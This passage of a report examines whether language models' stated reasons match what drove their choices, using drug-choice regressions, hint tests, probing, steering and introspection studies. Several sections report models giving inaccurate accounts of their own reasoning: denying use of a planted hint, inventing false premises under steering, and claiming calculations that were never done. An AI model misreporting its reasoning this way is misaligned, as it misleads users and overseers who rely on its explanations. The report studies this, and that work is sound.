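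We would also have to check that the effect survives reordering the drugs and rewording the sentence. If it does, it seems fair to say that safety has become a reason the model acts on in this conversation, starting with the first choice that depends on the sentence. This doesn't make the report about A true, since the model had already made that choice.

We could also test whether the model treats the reason as its own commitment by attributing the same sentence to another adviser. If the sentence has just as much effect, the model may be responding to any mention of safety. Safety can still be its reason for choosing C, but not because the model is sticking to what it said. Either way, the effect normally ends with the conversation, unless the system stores the reason in memory or developers train the model on the exchange.

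Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, would deny that even a lasting effect makes the reason the model's own. He argues that a model has no point of view from which to endorse or reject what it writes, and that drawing tokens at random is not choosing. He is right that randomness doesn't make anyone the author of a choice, but in this example the earlier sentence changes the probabilities before the draw. Keshet's argument that this can't count as responding to a reason relies on the claim that a model's states have only the meaning people give them, which conflicts with several of the theories of content.

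### Why fluent reasons are weak evidence

Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain themselves fits language models well, because training on human text teaches them which reasons people find plausible. But a person who explains her choice using a theory of what makes people choose things is at least using a theory about creatures like herself. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* that if people and models solve tasks in different ways, a model that imitates human explanations may give us little information about how it reached its own answer.

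Suppose that models write "because it is safer" 95% of the time when they choose an option for its safety, and 90% of the time when they choose it because it was listed first. Reading that explanation multiplies the odds that safety drove the choice by only about 1.06 (0.95/0.90). Now suppose that models write "because it came first" in 5% of runs when order drives the choice, and in 0.1% when safety does. Reading this explanation multiplies the odds that order drove the choice by 50.

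An admission like that would be much less informative if the user had just asked whether the order mattered. Models' training text also discusses order effects, and a model may agree with whatever explanation the question suggests. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did the opposite and denied a real effect.

A long, coherent defence of a reason is weaker evidence than it seems that the model acted on it. Human writing includes the claim "because it is safer" along with the follow-up questions, the replies and the admissions that safety isn't everything. A model that has learned these patterns can keep up the explanation for a whole conversation. Coherence is better evidence when the model has to commit to something these patterns don't supply, such as how much extra cost it would accept to prevent one stroke, and we can compare that answer with its later choices.

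### Two models that write the same sentence

Imagine two models that receive the same prompt to choose a drug from a list. Drug A is safer and is listed first. Both models pick A and write "because it is safer". Both believe that A is safer, and would say so if asked about safety alone. The *safety model* chose A because of this belief. The *order model* chose A because it was listed first, and the belief played no part. The table shows what each theory needs to distinguish the two models.

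| What fixes content | Does this separate the models? | What we have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Best overall interpretation | Not from this choice alone | The choice varies with the model's beliefs about safety |
| Inferential role | Not if we consider only inferences about drugs | The belief leads to the choice |
| The history of the words | No, the sentence means the same in both, though only one model's report is true | Evidence of what produced each choice |
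| Selected function | Not if training preserved the belief for the same purpose in both | The belief served that purpose in this choice |
| Conscious experience | Not if both have the same conscious thought | The thought produced the choice |

All of these theories allow that both models believe A is safer, but they need the addition to show that only one of them acted on that belief. Anscombe's view might not separate the models even with the addition. If both understood themselves at the time to be choosing the safer drug, she would apparently have to say that both chose it for that reason. But a doctor has good grounds to treat the models differently, because only one of them would have warned her against A if A had been dangerous.

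Interpretationism needs the fewest additions. On Lewis's version, the interpreter already knows what each model would do in other circumstances, including with the order reversed or the safety ratings swapped. The order model follows the order every time. But it may also warn users about overdoses and ask whether a patient is pregnant, so the interpreter may have to attribute to it both a belief that A is safer and a desire for safety, which together rationalize choosing A. This is Davidson's original problem again. To solve it, the interpreter has to add that this belief and desire played no part in the choice, and can support this by pointing out that the choice didn't vary with them. Davidson held both that interpretation determines which attitudes people have and that causation determines which of them they act on.

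Real models are unlikely to be so simple. Suppose A's safety adds 2 points to its score and first place adds another 2, with B's score fixed. Using the formula from the first section, the model picks A with these probabilities:

| | A comes first | B comes first |
|---|---|---|
| A is safer | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| The drugs are equally safe | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Here, coming first gives a drug 2 points. When A is safer and comes first, the model would still usually pick A if we made the drugs equally safe, but A's greater safety raises the probability from 0.88 to 0.98. "Because it is safer" is therefore true but incomplete. Davidson remarked that what people later call *the* reason was often only *a* reason when they acted. Leaving out the order matters most when order and safety favor different drugs. If A is safer but B comes first, the model is equally likely to pick either.

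Patterns of choice also can't always show which reason someone acted on in a particular case. Suppose a shopper goes by quality on some days and by position on others. If the best stockings are on the right today, we can't tell which she went by, even from a complete record of her habits. With a model, researchers can restore the exact prompt, along with anything the model wrote before answering, and change one thing at a time. This comes much closer to explaining the individual choice, but it doesn't show how the factor they changed affected the answer inside the network, so it leaves open whether the causal chain was deviant.

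### Two kinds of faithfulness

Researchers use the word "faithful" for two different relations between an explanation and an answer. An explanation is *causally faithful* if the answer depends on it. We can test this by editing a model's chain of thought to favour drug B and checking whether the model then recommends B. *Explanatory faithfulness* means correctly describing what produced the answer. This report has used the word in this second sense so far, as do Siegel and colleagues.

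An explanation can be causally faithful without being explanatorily faithful, and the reverse. The reason in "A. Safety." can be explanatorily faithful, but it isn't causally faithful because it comes after the answer. Suppose instead that a model always writes an argument for whichever drug is listed first, then recommends that drug based on the argument. Editing the argument changes the recommendation, so the argument is causally faithful. But it isn't explanatorily faithful, because it omits the order of the drugs, which determined which one the model argued for.

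Researchers can test explanatory faithfulness by inserting a word into a question and checking whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the word. An early version of this test counted only how often explanations mentioned the words that had changed the answer, so a model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole question in every explanation. Siegel and colleagues instead measure the correlation between whether a word changes the answer and whether the explanation mentions it.

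Suppose researchers insert 100 words, one at a time, and 20 of them change the answer. A model that mentions 16 of those 20 scores 80% on the early version of the test. If it also mentions 64 of the 80 words that made no difference, the correlation is zero, because it mentions 80% of the words in both groups. If it mentions only 8 of those 80, the correlation is about 0.66. Siegel and colleagues applied this measure to 62 models, mostly from before 2025, and found that larger models scored higher.

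Even a high correlation shows only that explanations mention the right words, not that they give them the right role. Sandis's point about nested reasons also applies to the model that always argues for the first drug. If the order makes A look safer to the model, and the model recommends A because A looks safer, then safety is the consideration it acts on and the order explains why. If the model would recommend A even after concluding that B was safer, then it cites safety without acting on it. We could test which is true by keeping A first and giving the model clear evidence that B is safer.

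## Comparing stated reasons with the pattern of choices

If drug A is both safer and listed first, a model that picks it could be going by either safety or order. Over hundreds of choices, the safer drug is sometimes listed later, so researchers can estimate how much safety and order each usually affect the model's choices, and compare those estimates with the reasons it gives.

### Four attributes and a fitted model

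Freedman and Toni did this with their pairs of drug profiles. They used 400 pairs to learn how each model chose and kept another 100 for testing. Each pair came in four versions, which varied the order of the attributes and which profile was called A, and each model answered every version three times. They repeated the experiment with public policies and software in place of drugs. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each in a "thinking" and a "non-thinking" setting.

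For each setting and subject, they fitted a logistic regression to the training choices. They coded low, medium and high as −1, 0 and 1, and subtracted B's level from A's to get a difference *d* for each attribute. The regression then estimates a coefficient β for each attribute, so that

log(P(A) / (1 − P(A))) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄.

The term β₀ captures any general tendency to pick A. Each product βd is one attribute's contribution, positive if it favours A and negative if it favours B. The attribute that contributes most towards the predicted choice is the inferred driver.

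The coefficients in this example are invented, and β₀ is zero.

| Attribute | Drug A | Drug B | Difference | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Medium | High | −1 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| Safety | High | Low | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Adherence | Medium | Low | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Durability | Medium | Medium | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 1.0, which gives A a probability of about 0.73. The predicted choice is A, and its driver is safety. Efficacy has the largest coefficient, but it counts against A, so it can't be the reason for choosing A. If the model writes "A. Safety.", its stated reason matches the driver. If it writes "A. Adherence.", its stated reason is something that helped A, but this still counts as a mismatch.

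The fitted models correctly predicted 80.4% of the test choices. Adding up the levels with equal weights predicted only 69%, so the language models seem to weight some attributes more than others. But the attribute a model named matched the inferred driver in only 61.0% of cases. Agreement ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano on software, without thinking, to 85% for GPT-5-mini on policy, with thinking. Thinking raised agreement for three of the four models on every subject. It lowered agreement for Ministral, whose two settings were separately trained versions.

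In two control versions of the drug problems, Freedman and Toni replaced durability with "Packaging Symmetry" or "Label Border Thickness". The models named these attributes in at most 0.3% of cases, and the regressions identified them as the driver in less than 2%. A state that only registered how many rows were marked "high" would have treated packaging symmetry like any other row. The models evidently responded to the labels' relevance to patients, or at least to whether people usually consider them important.

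We can't tell from the experiment whether a model's state concerns harm to patients or the safety row, because no prompt gave the model any reason to distrust the table. The coefficients are also ambiguous in the same way as the bets discussed earlier. A coefficient of 0.9 for safety could mean that the model cares a lot about safety but doubts the rating, or that it cares moderately and trusts the rating completely.

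### How good is 61%?

Even a model that always gave its true reason would probably not have scored much above 80%. When the regression predicts the wrong drug, the inferred driver is an attribute that favours the drug the model rejected, so a sensible reason for the actual choice counts as a mismatch.

Guessing could also do surprisingly well. Imagine a model that picks a drug and then names, at random, one of the attributes on which that drug is better. If there is only one, the model can't miss. Suppose the levels in the profiles were drawn uniformly. If the model's choices had nothing to do with the number of advantages, its drug would have one advantage in 56% of pairs, two in 36% and three in 8%. When the regression predicted the choice correctly, the guess would match the driver with probability

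0.56 + 0.36/2 + 0.08/3 ≈ 0.77.

If the model always picked the drug with more advantages, the figure would be about 0.59. Multiplying both figures by 0.804, to allow for wrongly predicted choices, gives a score of roughly 48% to 62%. So a score of 61% is weak evidence that the models knew what drove their choices. It also isn't evidence that they guessed at random, since a random guesser would often have named packaging symmetry.

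Some mismatches also occur when two attributes contribute almost equally. If safety contributes 0.9 and durability 1.0, a small error in one coefficient could change which is identified as the driver, and either answer would be reasonable. Freedman and Toni compared the attributes the model named with the drivers calculated for the drug it chose. These differed in 42% of the cases where the top two contributions were closest, and in 11% of those where they were furthest apart.

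They also had each model score how decisive each attribute was, from 0 to 1, in a new conversation where it made no choice. The highest-scoring attribute matched the driver 61.3% of the time. So models that had just made a choice were no better, overall, at naming its driver than the same models scoring the attributes without choosing. The comparison isn't exact, because the highest-scoring attribute could favour either drug. We would expect this result if a model's stated reason came from a general sense of what matters in medicine rather than from anything specific to the choice.

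The best evidence that some stated reasons were wrong comes from deleting attributes from the profiles. In 314 cases from three of the settings, the model named an attribute other than the driver. Deleting the driver from both profiles changed the model's choice in 59% of these cases, and deleting the named attribute changed it in 36%. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, since two answers to different versions of the same problem gave the same choice only about 73% of the time.

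Even so, the driver is reconstructed from a regression that describes a model's average tendencies, and a particular choice may have had an unusual cause. Freedman and Toni tried two other ways of fitting the drug choices, which predicted them about equally well but gave a different driver from the original in 7% to 11% of cases. The method also can't identify the order of the options as a driver. A strong tendency to pick A would show up in β₀, but only the four attributes can count as drivers, and the models had to name one of the four too. Freedman and Toni claim only that models behave as if they had local, probabilistic priorities, which fits Schwitzgebel's view of belief as a surface pattern.

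### Reporting weights that researchers instilled

The comparison is more informative if researchers choose the model's preferences themselves. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two models from 2024. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a flat. Each character's preferences consisted of random weights between −100 and 100 on five attributes, such as ceiling height. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices per character without showing the models the weights.

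They then used new choices to estimate the weights the models had learned, and asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they weighed each attribute. For GPT-4o, the reported and learned weights had a correlation of .54, where 1 would be a perfect linear match and 0 none. Without this training, the correlation was .10. The trained model couldn't have reached the higher figure by guessing from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The models also couldn't have worked out their weights by looking back at their choices, since those weren't in the conversation.

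Next, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. GPT-4o's correlation rose to .74. The training also improved the models' reports of their native weights, which they use for characters they haven't been trained on, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. For these weights, the correlation rose from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the highest correlation anyone has found in people is about .80.

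Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether this shows that the models have access to their reasons. Training on Macbeth's choices might have taught a model to choose low ceilings and, as a side effect, to say that Macbeth prefers them. Its reports would then be accurate without depending on the state that produces its choices, so they wouldn't meet Šekrst's second condition for self-reports to count as evidence.

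The improvement for native weights is even easier to explain as learned guessing. From training on reports, a model could learn how widely weights usually vary, or which attributes tend to get large ones. To test this, researchers could give a second model the same training and have it report the first model's native weights. If it did just as well, the first model's reports wouldn't require special access. Plunkett and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Binder and colleagues in which models predicted their own answers better than other models could. But a model can predict its answer by working it out and then describing the result, without access to the reasons for that answer.

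This training also matters for theories that tie content to selected function. Unlike ordinary annotators, Plunkett and colleagues knew the weights they had tried to instil and rewarded reports that matched them. On these theories, if the training preserved a state because it tracked the weights, the state is about the weights, and a wrong report is a malfunction. This would settle what the report is about, but not whether "ceiling height" stands for a distance in a building or a number in a prompt.

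### Explanations that help someone predict

We can also judge a reason by whether it helps other people predict what the model will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one task, a model reads a description of a patient, says whether he has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then has to predict what the first will say about a similar patient, with and without seeing the explanation. The measure is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

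gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or a third. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the best models' explanations removed roughly a third of the errors. Explanations helped much less with moral dilemmas (6% on average) than with one set of diabetes cases (43%).

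But a sensible explanation might help a predictor even if it came from a model with no special knowledge of the original decision. The researchers therefore replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. In the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. In the other families, a model's own explanations did better by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points. So the replacements achieved about nine-tenths of the gain.

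*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* attributes the rest of the advantage to privileged self-knowledge. The advantage can't all come from models rereading their own chains of thought, because the Gemma 3 models don't produce any and still had one. But a model might be better at guessing what would influence a similar model's choices. Using explanations from a closely related model, such as another version trained on nearly the same data, would help test this.

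These results give limited evidence about content. The predictor reads the explanation as ordinary English. If "his age was decisive" helps it predict what happens when only the age changes, the sentence's ordinary meaning fits how the model behaves. However, the comparison cases come from the same tables as the originals, so they don't show whether "age" refers to the patient's age or to the table's entry for age.

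Although explanations improved predictions on average, some were seriously misleading. In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For instance, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car go straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

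### Asking what would change the answer

Researchers can also ask a model to change the input just enough to reverse its own answer. In the drug example, a model that chose A for its safety might lower only A's safety rating. If it picks B when given the edited input in a fresh conversation, it was right about what would change its choice.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tried this with ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models from 2024. One task was to judge whether a film review was positive or negative. The smallest Llama model's edits reversed its own verdict 4% of the time, compared with 89% for the largest. Across both tasks, the rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size.

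This is good evidence that larger models can find changes that matter, but weaker evidence that they know their own reasons. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" would change almost any reader's verdict on a film, so a model can succeed by knowing about reviews in general. Choices between closely matched drugs would be a harder test, because different models could reasonably weigh the attributes differently.

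Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to list the words behind their verdict before editing the text. The edits then usually matched more closely the words that human annotators had marked as important, but they weren't consistently better at reversing the verdict. Asking for reasons can therefore make an explanation look more like a human's without making it more accurate.

### Answering "no" to both questions

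Some contradictions appear without any hints or edits. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", leaving out pairs where the same answer to both could be correct. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, was south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no, giving the reason that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When they reversed the question, it often answered no again, this time giving the reason that "south of" was not meaningful for places on different continents. It answered no in 99% of runs of the first question and 63% of runs of the second.

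Arcuschin and colleagues tested 4,834 such pairs and counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model did much worse on one version and its errors matched a general bias towards yes or no on that type of question. The share of unfaithful pairs ranged from 13% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. When they collected more responses from the models with lower rates, about three-quarters of the unfaithful pairs still met both criteria.

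They think the models are often biased towards an answer and then make up an argument for it. As evidence, they report that they could partly detect the bias inside the model before it began to reason. But they accept that the wording of a question might instead affect which facts the model recalls. It might recall one release date for a film when asked whether it came out earlier than another film, and a different date when asked whether it came out later. In that case, the recalled date could be a nested reason in Sandis's sense. Stating both films' release dates in the prompt would help to distinguish the explanations. If the contradictions disappeared, faulty recall would be the likelier cause.

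The contradictions raise doubts about content as well as accuracy. If a model gives a film two different release dates depending on the question, it is hard to say which date it believes, or whether it has a stable belief about the date. The Gemini case is more worrying for inferential-role theories. Someone who understands "south of" should see that if the river is north of the salt flat, the salt flat is south of the river. But this was one model's behaviour on an unusual comparison, so it doesn't show that the model lacks the concept.

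### Hidden hints

In earlier tests, researchers planted a cause for the model's answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added text favouring a particular answer to prompts. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), this significantly shifted the models' answers, although their chains of thought never mentioned it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran similar tests on reasoning models and found that they didn't always report what had influenced them. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* describes reasoning models that used a hint while explicitly denying they had seen one.

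Such a denial is plainly false, but an omission is harder to interpret. Suppose a prompt mentions that a professor prefers drug B. A model might pick B out of deference and then invent a medical argument. Or the remark might lead it to examine B more carefully, notice a real advantage, and choose B for that advantage. In the second case, its medical explanation would be incomplete but would still give the reason it acted on. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues more generally that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint in the prompt.

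Hint tests are also becoming less useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* points out that they work only when a hint sways the model, which happens less often with more capable models. If a model passes because the hint had no effect, the result shows that it resists hints but not that it would have reported the influence. The paper makes the same objection to tests that look for errors in reasoning, such as the one with contradictory questions.

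### Do these tests suit self-explanations?

*From Plausible to Actionable* argues that tests which change or delete parts of the input don't suit language models' self-explanations. One objection is that models are sensitive to trivial changes, such as a missing comma. If an answer changes when we delete the safety row, the cause may have nothing to do with safety. Asking for an explanation can also affect the answer. Repeated runs and varied prompts, like those Freedman and Toni used, reduce this problem but don't eliminate it.

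Another objection is that many tests assume that each part of the input contributes independently. Suppose a model recommends any drug that is either very safe or very effective, and drug A is both. Deleting either rating leaves the recommendation unchanged, so someone who deleted one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Freedman and Toni's main regression makes a similar assumption. But when they used an alternative that allowed for combinations of attributes, the agreement between named attributes and drivers was almost unchanged, at 60.5%.

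Models can also answer from memory. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that they may still attribute a sentiment to a text after researchers remove every word that expressed it. If an explanation cites particular words and deleting them doesn't change the answer, that counts against the explanation. But suppose the prompt identifies A as a real drug whose safety record the model knows. The model might still choose A for its safety after we delete the safety row. The test would then count against the claim that the model chose A because of its entry in that row, but not against the claim that it chose A because A harms fewer patients. We have to decide what the stated reason means before we can tell whether the test refutes it.

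Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, applies a related standard to models used to explain *human* decisions. Wang distinguishes between predicting what people choose, offering a plausible reason for a choice, and identifying what produced it, and thinks current evidence mostly supports only the first two. In Wang's view, researchers who claim the third should specify what the explanation is supposed to identify and show that a system that only predicts choices and then offers plausible reasons for them would fail the same test. They should also limit their claims to the kinds of decision they have tested.

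Wang's argument doesn't automatically apply to models explaining themselves, because the same weights produce a model's choices and its reports about them, whereas a model has no direct connection to what happened in a stranger's head. Still, it is reasonable in both cases to ask for a comparison with a weaker rival. Replacing a model's explanations with another model's provides that comparison fairly well, and the model's own explanations do better by only a few percentage points. Reversing the verdict on a film review doesn't provide it, since an outsider could probably do the same.

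Following Wang's demand to specify the target, researchers could adapt Freedman and Toni's experiment to test the content of a model's stated reasons. They could tell the model in half of the prompts that the safety row rates only how tamper-proof the bottle is, then fit a separate regression to those prompts. If the model's choices depend on expected harm to patients, the coefficient for the safety row should fall sharply, and the model should stop naming safety as its reason. If the coefficient falls but the model keeps writing "Safety", the row's new meaning has affected its choices but not its stated reasons.

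## Tracing reports to the states that produced the answer

To compare a model's stated reasons with its choices, researchers change the prompt and record what the model writes. They can also keep the prompt fixed and change the model's internal states. If one of those states represents drug A as safer and led the model to pick A, weakening that state should make the model less likely to pick A and less likely to give safety as its reason.

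Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an intervention of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024). When researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated a representation of Texas. When they replaced it with the representation of California, the answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". So the model had used its representation of Texas to reach the original answer, and a self-report citing Texas would have been correct.

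In the drug case, the model writes the letter before the reason, so if turning the state down makes it write "B", the new letter alone could change the reason. Researchers would therefore need two sets of runs, both with the state turned down. In one set, the model chooses freely, and in the other, the researchers write "A" for it and ask only for the reason.

| Free choice | Reason given for A | Likely explanation |
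|---|---|---|
| Moves towards B | No longer safety | The choice and the report both depend on the state |
| Moves towards B | Still safety | The choice depends on the state, but the report has another source |
| Stays with A | No longer safety | The report depends on a belief that played no part in the choice |
| Stays with A | Still safety | Neither depends on the state |

The order model, which represents A as safer but picks it because it comes first, could belong in the third row. No one has run the whole test on a choice like the one between the drugs, but several experiments cover parts of it.

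### Answers that come before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for a model's answer in its activations before it had written any reasoning. They gave five small models from 2024 four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible or whether a conclusion follows from some premises. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they recorded the activations at that last colon.

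They then built a probe, the kind of detector that other researchers have used to look for beliefs. They averaged the activations from questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted the "no" average from the "yes" average. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the "yes" average is (3, 1) and the "no" average is (1, 2), the difference is (2, −1). The probe scores a new question by how closely its activations point in that direction, measured by the cosine. Activations of (2, 1) score 0.6, which suggests "yes", and activations of (1, 3) score about −0.14, which suggests "no".

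Researchers often measure how well such a probe predicts with the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. Suppose three "yes" cases score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three "no" cases score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The "yes" case scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A probe no better than chance would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one would have an AUC of 1.

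Cox and colleagues found AUCs of at least 0.98 for all five models on anachronisms and on whether an action is socially acceptable. The AUCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 on sport and from 0.69 to 0.88 on logic. Written reasoning also helped most on logic. It raised one model's accuracy from 65% to 90%, so that model was probably still working out many of its answers as it wrote.

A model's stated reason can be true even if the model settled on its answer before writing the reason. In one of the anachronism questions, a man speaks into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. A model might notice the iPhone at once, settle on its answer, and then write that iPhones didn't exist in 1945.

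The early answers weren't final, either. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with three dots, the models kept their answers at least 80% of the time in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when the researchers substituted reasoning that pointed to the opposite answer, the models changed their answers on 52% to 78% of the anachronism questions, which suggests the early answers were initial leanings.

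### Pushing the answer the other way

A probe shows only that activations predict an answer. To test whether the activations also help produce it, researchers can *steer* the model, which means adding a multiple of the probe's direction to its activations while it writes. In the two-number example, adding (2, −1) twice to (1, 3) gives (5, 1), and the score rises from −0.14 to about 0.79.

A large enough disturbance can damage a model's reasoning, and a model reduced to guessing between two answers will change its answer about half the time. Cox and colleagues therefore also pushed the activations equally far in random directions at right angles to the probe's. The share of answers changed by these random pushes generally levelled off at around half, as expected from guessing. Pushing along the probe's direction changed more answers than the random pushes did for every model and task, most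 clearly in the two largest models.

When steering produced a wrong answer, the model sometimes invented a premise. One model, steered towards "yes" when asked whether a sentence about Lionel Messi was plausible, justified that answer by writing that he is a basketball player. In other cases the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow. A model told that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall repeated this, then concluded that it was implausible.

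The invented premises are more worrying for a doctor than conclusions that don't follow, because she can spot a bad inference herself. If a model that already leans towards drug A invents a trial in which A caused fewer strokes, its argument will look sound.

However, many of the steered models may have been reasoning badly rather than deliberately defending a settled answer. In a random sample of 200 steered answers, another model acting as judge found 47 with invented premises that led to the conclusion, 40 with true premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, 108 with both faults, and five that were sound. The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so in some cases it may have pushed the answer word directly without changing any earlier opinion.

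The method worked much less well on GPT-OSS 20B, the only reasoning model Cox and colleagues tried. Its AUC exceeded 0.9 only for anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect on the model's answers. They suggest that such models rely more on their written reasoning to reach an answer. But Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2025 study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the written steps had very little effect on the answers to mathematical questions. A reasoning model's answer may depend on its chain of thought as a whole but not on the particular step a reader finds convincing.

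### Carrying the one

Anthropic also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the size of the sum while another works out its last digit. An estimate in the nineties and a last digit of 5 together give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

Other models also add in unfamiliar ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of helix, and proposed that the models add by manipulating these helices.

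Whether the model's description was false depends on what it was describing. As an explanation of why the answer is 95, "6 and 9 make 15, so carry the 1" is part of a correct proof, whether or not anyone used it. As an account of how the model got the answer, the tracing suggests that it is mostly wrong, although the last digit of 6 + 9 did play a part.

An intervention could make the error plainer. If the model had carried a 1, removing the carry should have produced 85. If it used the two paths that Anthropic describes, disturbing the rough estimate should change the tens digit but not the final 5.

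But a mistake about how we add isn't quite a mistake about our reasons. Most people can't say how they recognise a face, and we don't usually conclude that they are wrong about why they went over to say hello. Similarly, a model that says it chose a drug "because it is safer" is giving a consideration, not describing how the network processed it. The arithmetic case is better evidence about where explanations come from. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from people's explanations but had to find its own way of doing them. It could have learned to explain choices between drugs from people's explanations too.

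Some of the model's other explanations did match its computation. For the square root of 0.64, the researchers found the intermediate step of taking the square root of 64. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, the model claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no trace of it. When they added a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from the hint. Their method captures only a fraction of what the network computes, though, so failing to find a trace is weaker evidence than finding one.

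### What would count as introspection

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes that a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism, and a causal process connects that state or mechanism to the report. This standard doesn't require consciousness or any special inner view.

Their first example fails. They asked a Gemini model to write a poem about elephants and explain how it wrote it. The model claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, but it was most likely imitating what human writers say about their work.

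In their other example, a model estimated its own "temperature", a setting that controls how random its output is. The software divides each token's score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. If the only candidates are tokens A and B, and A's score is one point higher, the model picks A with a probability of about 0.88 at a temperature of 0.5 and about 0.66 at 1.5. At 0.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 wrote that its recent responses had been consistent and unadventurous, and correctly concluded that the temperature was low. At 1.5, it wrote a rambling answer that denied it had a temperature.

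Comșa and Shanahan count the correct answer as a minimal case of introspection, but anyone who read the same responses could have inferred it. A doctor who asks for a model's reason wants to learn something she couldn't work out from the transcript.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets a stricter standard with four conditions:

- The report must be accurate.
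- It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
- This influence must be internal, and not pass through text the model has already written.
- The model must register the fact that it is in the state before reporting it.

The third condition excludes the temperature case. The last condition is meant to exclude a model that begins "I am thinking about" and then writes "love" only because researchers have stimulated whatever makes it write that word.

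### Predicting oneself

Another approach is to test whether a model knows things about itself that an equally well-informed outsider doesn't. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to answer questions about what they would do, such as whether their reply to a given prompt would be an even number. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was the stronger model. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions shifted to match.

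The models remained fairly poor at predicting their own behavior. Training raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from 33% to 49%, but the method failed on harder tasks, such as predicting features of a story the model would write.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested newer models without any special training. They distinguish *policy introspection*, knowing what you will do, from *mechanistic introspection*, knowing about the internal workings that make you do it. Their four tasks tested only policy introspection. A model had to predict a particular word of its own reply, predict what it would decide about a moral dilemma once it had reasoned about it, identify which of five similar questions had produced one of its replies, and write clues from which a fresh copy of itself could guess a word.

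The word-guessing game was too easy to be informative, since nearly every model scored above 90%. On the five similar questions, where random guessing would score 20%, models scored from 36% to 61%. Overall, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021, so a gap this large would arise only about 2% of the time if there were no real advantage).

The result for the dilemmas was more surprising, because GPT-5.2's predictions of its reasoned choices, made without reasoning, were much closer to those choices than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues measure the gap by summing p × log(p/q) over the options, where *p* is an option's probability after reasoning and *q* is its probability in the immediate answers or the predictions. Suppose a model chooses option A in 90% of runs after reasoning and in 50% when it answers immediately, but predicts without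 reasoning that it will choose A 80% of the time. With these invented figures and natural logarithms, the gap is about 0.37 for the immediate answers and 0.04 for the predictions.

This could be self-knowledge, but if Naphade and colleagues' explanation is right, the model may have predicted its considered choice simply by considering the dilemma more carefully. In a smaller model, they found that asking for a prediction made the network spread its attention more widely over the dilemma, and that this accounted for about a quarter of the change in its answer. They conjecture that the wider attention leads to a more careful analysis.

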